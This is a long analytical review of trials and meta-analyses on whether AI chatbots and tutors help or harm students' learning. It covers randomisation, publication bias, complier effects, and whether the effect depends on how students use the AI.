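Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor built for a college physics course. Benedek and Sziklai report that students learned significantly more in less time with the tutor than in an active-learning class, where students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. The result is impressive because active learning is a tougher comparison than a textbook. But the experiment tested a carefully designed lesson, so we can learn little from it about students who paste their homework into ChatGPT.

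The comparison of two economics classes at the University of Massachusetts, described earlier, is much weaker evidence. The section with AI had 29 students and the section without it had 28, according to UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same*. The researchers did not assign individual students at random. With only one class in each group, any other difference between the classes would look like an effect of AI.

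Even if each student had been randomly assigned, the margin of error would have been about ±0.5 SD, so "the same" scores are compatible with a loss more than twice as large as the Turkish one, or with an equally large gain. Students in the AI section also said they spent less time on homework and exam preparation. If that is accurate, they may have learned as much in less time, but outsourcing the work to AI would look the same in the early weeks.

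### Why do the results differ in sign?

Several other trials help narrow down the reasons. Their descriptions and effect sizes come from Contractor and Reyes, who collected 14 randomised studies with unaided tests.

Franco and colleagues (2026) taught Esperanto to 572 students at the University of Nottingham. Some practised with ChatGPT, some with ChatGPT and written advice on using it to learn, and the rest could only browse the web. Fischer and colleagues (2025) gave 334 students in Berlin an economics text, with or without a GPT-4 tutor that drew on the text. Bassner and colleagues (2026) had students in Munich do a programming exercise with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor designed to guide them, or without AI.

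| Trial and subject | AI tool | Comparison group | Effect on unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, maths | Plain chatbot | Notes and textbook | −0.19 SD |
| | Chatbot that gives hints | Notes and textbook | −0.01 SD |
| Li, Liu and Ye, analytics | Plain chatbot | Search engine | −4.2 points |
| | Chatbot that gives hints | Search engine | +9.2 points |
| Contractor and Reyes, new topic | Plain chatbot | Web without AI | +0.28 SD |
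| Franco and colleagues, Esperanto | Plain chatbot | Web without AI | +0.04 SD |
| | Plain chatbot with written advice | Web without AI | −0.12 SD |
| Fischer and colleagues, economics | Tutor based on the text | Text only | +0.34 SD |
| Bassner and colleagues, programming | Plain chatbot | No AI | −0.01 SD |
| | Tutor that guides | No AI | −0.07 SD |

Whether the chatbot gives answers or hints clearly matters in some settings. The Turkish and Chinese trials each randomly assigned two versions of the same model, and the version that gave hints led to better results in both. In a trial of 95 undergraduates, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that a structured set of prompts improved construction engineering scores by 0.78 SD compared with unguided AI use. But guidance made no clear difference in Munich or Nottingham. Answer-giving also can't explain all the results, because the Middlebury students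 had ordinary ChatGPT and still gained.

The effect on learning may depend more on whether the chatbot can do the task that students are later tested on. In Turkey and in the analytics courses, students practised problems and then solved similar ones alone, so those who copied answers missed the practice they needed for the test. At Middlebury, the test covered the essay's topic, gene editing, which students could still read about even if AI helped them with the essay.

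This fits the programming trials less well. A chatbot can write a whole programming exercise, so plain access should have hurt learning there too, but it made almost no difference in Munich. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) likewise found no overall effect on learning in the two laboratory experiments in *Training to Code with Generative AI*. The estimates were positive, at 0.25 and 0.42 SD, but with 107 and 69 students they could easily be due to chance. In the first experiment, students couldn't copy and paste, which may have made ChatGPT harder to misuse.

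The mix of gains and losses doesn't fit the expectation that a chatbot should look better when the comparison group has a poor alternative. The Turkish students without AI had only their notes and textbook, yet they did better than the students with GPT Base. The physics tutor did well even against active learning. Three trials in the table compared plain ChatGPT with searching or browsing the web. ChatGPT led to a gain at Middlebury, a loss in the analytics courses and almost no difference in Nottingham.

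*Learning by Chatting?* (2026) also compared ChatGPT with Google for learning about nutrition over several days. The ChatGPT group scored lower on the final test (p = 0.069), but that p-value appears to be one-sided. The usual two-sided value would be about 0.14, which is weak evidence of a difference. The choice of comparison group probably affects the size of the results more than their direction.

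If chatbots helped students remember things only briefly, early tests would show gains and later ones losses. The evidence is mixed. *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (Akgun, 2025) compared ChatGPT, Google and an electronic textbook among 123 students, and an early advantage over the textbook group disappeared by the retention test. At Middlebury, the estimate fell from 0.28 to 0.21 SD, but a drop that small could be due to chance.

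Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) ran a trial with 69 young beginners in programming. The students with AI did as well as the others straight after training and scored 0.41 SD higher a week later, although that lead was only marginally significant. The harm in Turkey appeared on exams that followed the practice sessions. The delay before testing therefore doesn't distinguish the favourable trials from the unfavourable ones. But none of these tests came after months of regular use, which is when the largest losses appeared in China.

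Results vary within academic subjects as well as between them. Maths scores fell in Turkey but rose by 0.26 SD in a teacher-led programme in Sierra Leone. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant differences by discipline, programme length, task type or model version. This is weak evidence that these factors don't matter, because other differences between the poorly matched studies could hide their effects.

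Incentives may also explain the contradictory results. Benedek and Sziklai consider them the most likely cause, because experiments that pay students differ from courses that grade them. At Middlebury, each correct answer earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes, and students had nothing more pressing to do for 35 minutes. This gave them a reason to learn the topic, whereas a student with three assignments due on Friday has a reason to just finish them. No trial here has varied both incentives and AI access, which would test this directly.

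### Averaging the trials

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Contractor and Reyes find an average effect of +0.19 SD across 14 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29. They included only randomised trials with at least 50 students, an unaided test and a comparison group without AI, so their average comes closer to measuring learning than most such averages do. But it combines plain chatbots with AI tutors and does not adjust for unpublished trials.

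When trials that find no significant gain go unpublished, the average effect in published trials can be much too high. Suppose that a chatbot has no effect, that researchers run many trials with 50 students per group, and that journals accept only significant gains. A trial then needs a gain of at least 0.39 SD to be published. About one in 40 will reach that by chance, and the published trials will show an average gain of 0.47 SD even though the true effect is zero.

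Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, found strong evidence of severe publication bias in 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. Adjusting for it reduced the average effect to 0.196 SD, about a third of its original size (95% credible interval: 0.000 to 0.323).

That is almost the same as the average from the 14 trials, but the match is probably a coincidence, because Bartoš and colleagues cover older kinds of AI as well as chatbots. They estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −1.5 to +1.9 SD, a range so wide that the average is little help in predicting the effect of a particular tool in a particular school. They found no type of study that consistently showed benefits.

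Publication bias may distort the evidence less in maths. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis, estimates an average gain of 0.50 SD from generative AI in maths, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.72, and a 27% probability of publication bias. But the plain chatbot in Turkey lowered scores, so a positive average doesn't guarantee that a given tool will help.

### The retraction of a favourable meta-analysis

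One of the most widely cited claims that ChatGPT improves learning came from a meta-analysis that has since been retracted. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a paper that combined 51 studies and reported a large positive effect on learning performance. The journal, *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, retracted it in a *Retraction Note* (Wang and Fan, 2026) dated 22 April. The notice, as quoted by GovTech, states that discrepancies in the analysis "undermine the confidence the editor can place in the validity" of its results. TechSpot's *Major ChatGPT education study retracted after flaws found* reports that Wang and Fan did not respond to the publisher's correspondence about the retraction.

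By then, hundreds of papers had cited it. Benedek and Sziklai, who are sceptical of AI in education, had presented it in October 2025 as evidence for the optimistic side. The retraction removes that evidence, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmful or change the quality of the 51 underlying studies.

Many of those studies may not have been informative. According to Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Lawson and colleagues examined the research behind this meta-analysis and another favourable one, and found that in most of the studies, the ChatGPT group and the comparison group did not get properly comparable teaching. If one class gets ChatGPT plus new exercises and the other gets its usual lessons, random assignment can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the exercises. Patrick O'Neill audited a sample of meta-analyses on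 AI in education and concluded that none provided a valid basis for its claims.

*Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights*, a commentary, argues that the choice of outcome measures also significantly limits what anyone can conclude from the field. A meta-analysis that used practice scores from the Turkish experiment would record a 48% improvement for GPT Base, while one that used exam scores would record a 17% loss for the same students.

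## What do trials show when students can ignore the tool?

When students can ignore an AI tool, many hardly use it. Trials of such tools can therefore help a school decide whether to offer an AI tutor, but they show little about heavy chatbot use. Their results are also mixed. At the University of Maryland, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower among students with access to a course tutor, while at 19 universities, AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes raised exam scores by about 0.3 SD. In principle, researchers can use such trials to measure selection bias directly, but the trials so far have been too small or too complicated.

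### Three numbers from one trial

Suppose a university randomly offers an AI tutor to half of its students, and the other half can't get it. Of the students offered the tutor, 30% use it. They were already weaker than the rest, and using the tutor lowers their scores by 10 points.

| Students | Average with the offer | Average without the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tutor if offered it (30%) | 470 | 480 |
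| Would ignore it (70%) | 500 | 500 |
| All | 491 | 494 |

The effect of the offer, or intention-to-treat effect, is 491 − 494 = −3 points.

Economists call the students who use a tool only because of the offer compliers. Nobody can pick them out in the group without the offer. But if the offer made no difference to the 70% who ignored it, the whole 3-point loss must come from the other 30%, so

effect on compliers = effect of the offer ÷ increase in the share using the tool = −3 ÷ 0.30 = −10 points

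Among students offered the tutor, the difference between users and non-users is 470 − 500 = −30 points. A survey would show only this difference, which makes the tutor look three times as harmful as it is.

A trial can show how users would have scored without AI, which surveys like PISA can't. The students who weren't offered the tutor average 494. If 70% of them average 500, like the students who ignored the tutor, the remaining 30% must average (494 − 0.70 × 500) ÷ 0.30 = 480. Users would therefore have scored 20 points below non-users even without the tutor, so 20 points of the gap between them are selection bias.

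### When the subtraction works

The offer must affect scores only by getting students to use the tool, which economists call the exclusion restriction. Suppose instructors with the tutor also hold fewer office hours, which lowers every score in their classes by 2 points. The effect of the offer becomes −5 points, and dividing by 0.30 gives −16.7. The estimated selection bias would then be 13 points instead of 20.

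Students without the offer must also be unable to get the tool. If they can get it, many users would have used it without the offer, and the division doesn't estimate the tool's effect on them. The two estimates could then differ because the tool affects compliers and other users differently. Even for compliers, the division works only if the offer doesn't put anyone off using the tool. Students can also shrink the measured effect of the offer by passing the tutor's explanations on to friends in the other group.

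A trial that meets all these conditions also has to be very large. With 500 students in each group, dividing by 0.30 widens the margin of error from about ±12 PISA points to ±41, so the researchers couldn't distinguish a selection bias of 20 points from none. They would need about 8,500 students in each group to reduce the margin to ±10 points, or fewer if they had the students' earlier test scores.

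### Encouragement by email in Chile

The economist Sebastian Gallegos built a chatbot for an econometrics course at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile, using ChatGPT and ten semesters of course materials. University rules didn't allow him to keep it from any student, so he randomly chose a third of the students to get three emails encouraging them to use it in the days before the midterm exam (Gallegos 2026, *Guidance Over Adoption*).

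The emails raised the share of students who used the chatbot from 51% to 62%. Midterm grades were 0.05 SD higher among the 101 students in the email group than among the other 202, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dividing by the increase in use gives an estimated gain of 0.48 SD for students who used the chatbot only because of the emails. The margin of error is about ±2 SD, too wide to rule out very large gains or losses.

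Gallegos did not compare the grades of users and non-users. That comparison would have been of limited use, because about five in six users in the email group would have used the chatbot without the emails.

Before the final exam, a new random half of the students got three emails on how to study with the chatbot. The emails included prompts that told it to act as a tutor, withhold the final answer and set practice questions. This time, grades rose by 0.22 SD (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41), and the pass rate rose by 13 percentage points from 65%. Among business students, whose exam had two parts, the gain came from the open questions, not the multiple-choice ones.

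These emails also raised use by 11 percentage points. If they had worked only by attracting new users, each new user would have gained 2 SD, which isn't believable. If the gain is real, most of it probably came from students who would have used AI anyway but now used it differently. Students may also have pasted the prompts into ordinary ChatGPT, since 95% of those who didn't get the emails were already studying with AI.

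Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption. This is plausible, but the difference between the two results is about 0.17 SD, with a standard error of roughly 0.15, so it could be due to chance. Students also had more reason to follow advice before the final because that exam mattered more for passing the course.

### A rarely used tutor in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a much larger trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, a maths practice website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but doesn't supply answers. Students in those grades who were behind in maths used the website during their existing daily remedial sessions, with a teacher present. The other grades kept their usual sessions,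 often with other practice software.

Students in the chosen grades averaged 30 minutes of practice a week over two school years. They could hardly avoid the website while practicing, but they could ignore Khanmigo, and mostly did. Although 96% tried it in the second year, the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a reasoning step. The rest were mostly bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, and messages such as "idk".

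Scores on the district's maths test rose by about 0.06 SD per school year, though that estimate is only marginally significant. The gain in the second year was 0.08 SD. Some students had left the remedial sessions because they had caught up, and the implied gain for a student who took part all year was 0.14 SD.

Oreopoulos and Low attribute most of the gain to practice, because other research has found similar gains per hour from Khan Academy without AI. In a short companion experiment in the same district, they and their colleagues randomly assigned access to an AI tutor itself. Students with access were more likely to answer the next question correctly, but the estimated gains on a test a week later were small and imprecise.

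Their figures also allow a rough version of the selection check. Among students with Khanmigo who had the same starting score, each extra weekly chat was associated with an end-of-term score 0.006 SD higher. The randomised comparison gives a gain of 0.040 SD per term and 1.75 extra chats a week, or 0.023 SD per weekly chat. (Oreopoulos and Low give 0.040 SD, apparently because they measure growth over a whole year.) The 0.023 is much too high, because it counts everything students gained from half an hour of weekly practice as a gain from the chats. The difference between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence that the students who chatted more would otherwise have learned less.

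The check works better for practice. In the comparison between students, each extra skill mastered per week was associated with scores 0.015 SD higher. The randomised comparison gives 0.040 ÷ 2.9 = 0.014 SD. The match suggests that adjusting for starting scores removed most of the selection bias in this case. The evidence is weak, though, because the randomised figure has a margin of error of about ±0.013 SD and students in the other grades also practised skills that nobody counted.

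### Lower grades in Maryland

In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland tested its own AI assistant before deciding whether to give it to all 40,000 students. A randomly chosen half of 30 professors added the assistant to their classes (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The trial covered 2,379 students in subjects from English to biology, and none of them had to use it.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the AI assistant. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, which was only marginally significant. Recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 SD.

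Yet only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had just one session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that losses this large can't have come from so little use. By the division used above, a 0.29 SD drop in the average grade would require each user to lose 1.9 SD, enough to take an average student to the bottom 3% of the class. The fall in participation would require a drop of 6 SD per user.

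If the losses are real, most of them must therefore have had some other cause. Liu and colleagues point to the wider AI environment at the university. Students may have taken the official assistant as permission to use ChatGPT, in which case the harm came from offering the assistant rather than from the assistant itself. The professors with the assistant may also have happened to grade more strictly or set fewer online quizzes. With only 30 professors, a few unusual ones can shift the result, and course grades, unlike scores on a common exam, depend on each professor's standards.

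The trial is also a poor test of AI tutoring. Professors could switch the assistant to a mode that guides students towards an answer, but only two had it on at the end of the term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11% were for practice or test preparation. As of October 2026, the university was still holding off on a wider release (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*).

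### Higher exam scores at 19 universities

A month later, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reported gains from a trial that also randomised by class. The researchers invited instructors in subjects such as statistics and data analytics to design AI tools for their own courses, and randomly chose which classes would start immediately and which would wait a term. The instructors built tutors, coaching chatbots, simulations and role-plays, with technical support from the researchers.

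Li and colleagues measured learning with exams taken without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision. They compared how much scores had changed from earlier years in classes that had the tools and in classes still waiting for them. Scores rose by 0.32 SD more in classes with the tools when students were weighted equally (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), and by 0.26 SD more when classes were weighted equally.

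This is better evidence about learning than the Maryland grades, but the treatment included more than a chatbot. Instructors who spend weeks designing a tool for their course may also explain the material better or write clearer exercises. They also knew whether their class had the tools, which could have influenced the exams if they wrote their own. As in Maryland, use was uneven. About half of the 25 instructors reported this, and one said that some students used the tool a lot "while the rest used it once". Without figures on individual use, nobody can use the gain to estimate the effect on students who used the tools.

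### Lessons where ignoring the tool is hard

In Sierra Leone, maths teachers built Google's Gemini into half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. The trial, reported in *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026), covered 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 classrooms. Students used Guided Learning, a mode that coaches them through problems. The average student used it for 15 hours, according to Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI*, compared with the 12 hours the researchers had asked teachers for.

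Offering the tool raised maths scores by 0.26 SD. Nearly everyone in the classrooms offered it presumably used it, so the effect on users should be about the same. The estimate is less certain than one might expect from the number of students, because the trial had only 24 classrooms in each group, according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry. Google also helped run this test of its own product. The World Bank trial in Nigeria, which found a gain of 0.31 SD, also tested guided use, as Gallegos notes.

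Supervision doesn't guarantee use, however. Stanford researchers studied an AI reading platform in two American school districts, where children worked with human tutors alongside the software. Students were supposed to have two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Oreopoulos and Low report that the tutors got children to use the platform more, but the children's reading didn't improve.

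| Trial | Supervision | Use among students with the offer | Outcome | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos, encouragement | None | 62% (51% without the emails) | Midterm exam | +0.05 SD |
| Gallegos, guidance | None | 60% (49% without the emails) | Final exam | +0.22 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Teacher in daily sessions | 30 minutes of practice and under two chats a week | District maths test | +0.06 SD per year |
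| Liu and colleagues | None | 15% at least once | Final course grade | −0.37 SD (same course) |
| Li and colleagues | Differed by class | Uneven | Exam without AI | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | Teacher-led lessons | 15 hours in eight weeks | Maths test | +0.26 SD |

### Who uses an optional tool?

The kind of student who chooses to use a tool varies from place to place. In Maryland, students with the lowest high-school grades were generally the most likely to try the assistant, though not all the differences were significant. In the Stanford study, users were "more likely to be higher achieving" and less likely to receive special education, according to K-12 Dive. Comparing users with non-users would therefore probably make the Maryland assistant look worse than it is, and the tool in the Stanford study look better than it is.

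A study of Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor, probably has the same problem as the Stanford study. Among 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona, those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. Barshay cautions that the more frequent users may have been more motivated. In Tennessee, half an hour of practice a week raised scores by only about 0.06 SD a year. This supports her caution because solving two problems a week seems unlikely to have a larger effect, although the software, students and tests differed.

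The trial at 19 universities also shows that opinions can mislead. Students who said the AI tools had improved their course were much more likely to recommend it than students who said the tools had made it worse (3.98 against 2.96 on a five-point scale). But course evaluations were no better in classes with the tools than in classes without them (estimated effect −0.11 SD, confidence interval −0.31 to +0.10). Students who enjoy a course probably also like its AI tools.

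### Why heavy users are missing

Trials of optional tools can't show what heavy use does to the students who choose it. In the first Chilean experiment, about 51 of every 100 students would have used the chatbot without any emails, and 38 didn't use it even with them. The estimated effect applies only to the remaining 11, called compliers, who would use the chatbot only if they got the emails. Students who already have ChatGPT do their homework every night are unlikely to be in that group.

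Students in these trials also use AI too little to show the effects of heavy use. Even in Sierra Leone, they spent about two hours a week with AI, in lessons led by a teacher. In the Chinese county, the largest losses were among students who used chatbots for five hours a week or more, mostly for homework. When students in the comparison group already use ChatGPT, as in Chile, a trial measures only the effect of adding another tool.

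Researchers could study heavy use by recruiting students who use chatbots every day and paying a random half of them to cut back for a term. If heavy use lowers scores by 28 PISA points and half of the paid students cut back enough to avoid the whole loss, the paid group would score 14 points higher on average than the unpaid group. A trial with about 800 students in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Adjusting for an earlier test score that correlates at 0.8 with the final one would reduce the number needed to about 300 per group. The result would apply only to students willing to cut back for money, but they would be heavy users, unlike the compliers in Chile.

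## Does the harm depend on what the AI is used for?

The harm probably depends on what the AI is used for. Students seem to learn less when a chatbot does practice they would otherwise have done themselves, and they can learn more when it explains something or checks their work. The best evidence comes from the trials described earlier, which randomly gave students a chatbot offering either hints or answers. Records from a maths website also show that students spend much less time on problems a chatbot can solve. Studies that sort students by what they ask a chatbot to do are weaker evidence, because stronger students may ask for different things.

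### Why practice matters

People remember something better after recalling it than after rereading it. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 180 undergraduates study a short passage about the sun or sea otters over four periods. In each period, students either read the passage or wrote down everything they could remember of it, without being told what they had missed.

| Study periods | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
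|---|---|---|
| Four reading | 83% | 40% |
| Three reading, one recall | 78% | 56% |
| One reading, three recall | 71% | 61% |

Students who only read went through the passage about 14 times, compared with three or four times for those who read in just one period. They were also the most confident that they would remember it a week later, but they remembered the least. Recall periods were twice as long as reading periods, which could have helped. But in another experiment, Roediger and Karpicke made the periods equally long, and students who practiced recall still remembered more after a week, 56% compared with 42%.

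*Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* reports an advantage for retrieval practice of about 0.50 to 0.63 SD across many experiments. Of the ten study methods Dunlosky and colleagues rate in *Improving Students' Learning With Effective Learning Techniques*, practice testing gets a high rating, self-explanation a moderate one, and rereading and summarising low ones.

Suppose a student has ten equations to solve for homework. If she solves them herself, she has to remember the method each time, try it, notice when it goes wrong and fix it. If a chatbot solves them and she reads the solutions, she sees the method ten times but never has to recall it. Her homework is perfect and the method feels familiar, so she and her teacher have little reason to worry before the exam.

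A chatbot can add practice. If a student would have given up at the third of ten equations, a hint lets her try the other seven. The chatbot can also point out a mistake while she still remembers how she made it, or set her more questions. Psychologists distinguish instrumental help-seeking, which is asking for just enough help to continue alone, from executive help-seeking, which is asking someone to do the next step. Executive help-seeking tends to go with poorer learning, according to *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026).

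Handing some tasks to AI may do less harm than handing over others. Since summarising is not a very effective way to study, a student who has a chatbot summarise a chapter may learn almost as much if she still reads the chapter, but much less if she doesn't. PISA's question about summarising doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

### Less time on problems a chatbot can solve

If students use chatbots instead of practising, we would expect them to spend less time on problems that chatbots solve easily. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data on 3.2 million attempts between 2015 and 2025 on ALEKS, a website that teaches maths and adapts to each student's level. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require them to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen.

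This is a difference-in-differences comparison of problems instead of students, so it doesn't matter which students choose to use AI. The formula is

average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (quarters since ChatGPT's release, for word problems only)

The topic effects control for lasting differences in difficulty between topics, and the quarter effects control for changes that affect every topic, such as a faster website. For college students, β is −0.0284, which amounts to a fall of about 27% over 11 quarters (e^(11 × −0.0284) − 1).

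| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

There was no detectable change in Grade 5, where children probably have less freedom to use chatbots. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall nearly as large as the one in middle school.

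The table shows the estimated fall by the end of the period, assuming a steady decline. Assuming a single drop when ChatGPT came out instead gives a fall of 10% for college students and 14% for high-school students. A curve that lets the decline speed up fits the data better and gives a fall of about 42% for both groups, but Rismanchian and colleagues distrust this curve because it shows students spending slightly more time on word problems at first. All three models show a fall, but its size is uncertain.

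To check whether students had simply become quicker at word problems, the researchers used 12.2 million response times from an ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to assign new students to maths courses. Time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests but didn't change in supervised ones. The obvious explanation is that students use chatbots when nobody is watching.

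### Did students also know less?

Students usually take the placement test at home first, practise on the website and then retake the test. The software picks one of the 30 questions in each test regardless of how well the student is doing. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 6,698 answers that students gave to such questions in supervised tests.

Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% over 11 quarters (95% confidence interval 2% to 44%). Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a student who would have got 60% right would now get 53%, a loss of roughly 0.16 SD. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which would take the same student from 60% to about 74%. A college that looked only at unsupervised tests would think its students were getting better at word problems.

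Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI is the only explanation they can identify that predicts the whole pattern. But the two changes could have separate causes. Students using chatbots during the test would explain the rise in unsupervised results, and weaker reading could explain the fall in supervised ones. Word problems require more reading than graph problems, and PISA reading scores also fell between 2022 and 2025. The two types of problem showed no clear difference in trend before ChatGPT, but these records begin only in mid-2020.

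The researchers also couldn't see who used AI. Because the study times and test results come from different groups of students, nobody can check whether the students who rushed through word problems were the ones who later got them wrong.

Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there. The company sells maths practice, so it may benefit from evidence that practice matters. But the study also suggests that students can easily bypass ALEKS, which doesn't help the company promote it.

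### Sorting students by what they ask for

*The StudyChat Dataset* (McNichols, Ikram and Lan, 2025) contains 16,851 messages from 203 students in an artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The students could use a ChatGPT-like chatbot for assignments but not in exams. In autumn 2024, students who mainly asked about programming and computer-science concepts averaged 89 on the exams. Students who had the chatbot write both code and reports averaged 83.8, although both groups had similar assignment scores.

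This fits the practice explanation, but the evidence is weak. Once McNichols and colleagues accounted for students' earlier scores, adding each student's group didn't significantly improve the predictions. They also compared the number of messages of each type with each assignment and exam score, and found 20 statistically significant links. With up to about 700 such comparisons, chance alone would produce around 35.

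In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) examined what students asked for in the two coding experiments described earlier, where access to ChatGPT had no clear overall effect. The laboratory's computers had accidentally blocked copy and paste in the first experiment. When the researchers allowed it in the second, students sent an average of 7.7 messages instead of 4.5, and the share asking for solutions rose from 42% to 64%, but students didn't ask for more explanations.

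Among students with ChatGPT, those who could copy and paste completed 1.7 more of the 24 practice exercises than those who could not, but scored about the same on the unaided test. Lehmann and colleagues still conclude that asking for solutions reduces understanding, because the students who could copy and paste got 1.4 fewer test questions right than students who completed as many exercises without it. This comparison is misleading for the same reason as controlling for study time. A student who reaches exercise 18 by pasting in answers is probably weaker than one who gets there without pasting, and would have scored lower anyway.

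The evidence that explanations help has a similar problem. Among students who had completed the same number of exercises, each request for an explanation was associated with 0.25 more correct answers, but the researchers found no difference when they didn't adjust for progress.

Lehmann and colleagues also studied 113 students in two Dutch graduate programming courses. They measured how closely each homework answer resembled ChatGPT's code and used ChatGPT outages to separate the effect of using it from differences between students. Submitting code identical to ChatGPT's lowered grades on each later question by 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale.

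That estimate seems too large. The average answer already had a similarity of 0.42, so copying ten answers would add about 5.8 to a student's total similarity. By that estimate, later grades would fall by 0.35, in courses where homework grades averaged 0.95. The later questions were also homework, so students could use ChatGPT on those too. The result is some evidence that copying harms learning, but it doesn't measure how much students could do unaided.

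### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly gave half of 52 programmers an AI assistant while they learned to use Trio, an unfamiliar Python library. All 52 had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or 0.74 SD. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.

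The programmers without AI typically ran into three errors, compared with one for those with AI, and outscored them most on questions about finding errors. We would expect this if fixing mistakes is useful practice. But participants received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as possible, so they had a strong reason to let AI do the work and less reason to learn than a student preparing for an exam.

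*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a blog post, objects that the comparison was unfair because the programmers without AI also lacked ordinary tools such as code completion. It probably was unfair, but lacking those tools should have made learning harder for them, and they still scored higher than the programmers with AI.

Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted 24 of them into six patterns of use. The 12 who asked about concepts or sought explanations averaged 69% on the quiz, while the 12 who relied on AI to write or fix their code averaged 33%. The programmers without AI averaged about 66%. These averages alone don't establish that AI does no harm as long as people ask it for explanations.

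### Better questions or better students?

That conclusion may be wrong because the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understands programming well may ask about a concept and write the code herself, while someone who is lost may ask for all the code. The first programmer will probably score higher on the quiz, even if asking for explanations would have reduced both programmers' learning by the same small amount.

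The table shows how much this could matter if scores follow a bell curve with an SD of about 21 percentage points, the SD implied by the reported difference.

| Pattern | Score with AI | Score without AI if patterns are unrelated to ability | Score without AI if the stronger half sought explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sought explanations | 69% | 66% | 83% |
| Had AI write or fix code | 33% | 66% | 50% |

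If patterns of use are unrelated to ability, AI did not harm the people who sought explanations but lowered the others' scores by 33 points. If all the stronger programmers sought explanations, the two groups lost 14 and 17 points, so how people used AI made almost no difference. The true effects are probably between these estimates, since ability is unlikely to determine use completely. Each pattern also includes only two to seven people.

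The same problem affects other studies. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people practising fractions could ask ChatGPT for hints, answers or full solutions. Contractor and Reyes report that those who asked for hints later scored 0.29 SD higher on unaided problems than those who asked for answers. The researchers had assigned access to AI, but participants chose what to ask for. Students in the Chinese county also chose whether to keep spending as long on homework after they started using AI.

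Selection can also make a good use of AI look harmful. In StudyChat, several kinds of questions about an assignment's details were associated with lower scores on it. The questions may have come from confused students, who might have done even worse without an answer.

### Assigning the way students use AI

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding how students use AI, as they did in the trials of hint-giving chatbots in Turkey and China. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) describes a physics experiment with a subtler difference between its two AI groups. Some students chose both what they needed help with and what kind of help they got. Others could only say what they were stuck on, and the software chose between hints, explanations and extra practice. A third group got no AI help.

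In a mathematics course on writing proofs, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) compared 75 students randomly assigned to get AI early with 78 who got it later. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points, but midterm scores without AI were similar, at 69.95 and 71.52. Because the study randomized when students got AI, not how they used it, it shows the average effect of early access but not whether students would have done better if they had all asked for hints.

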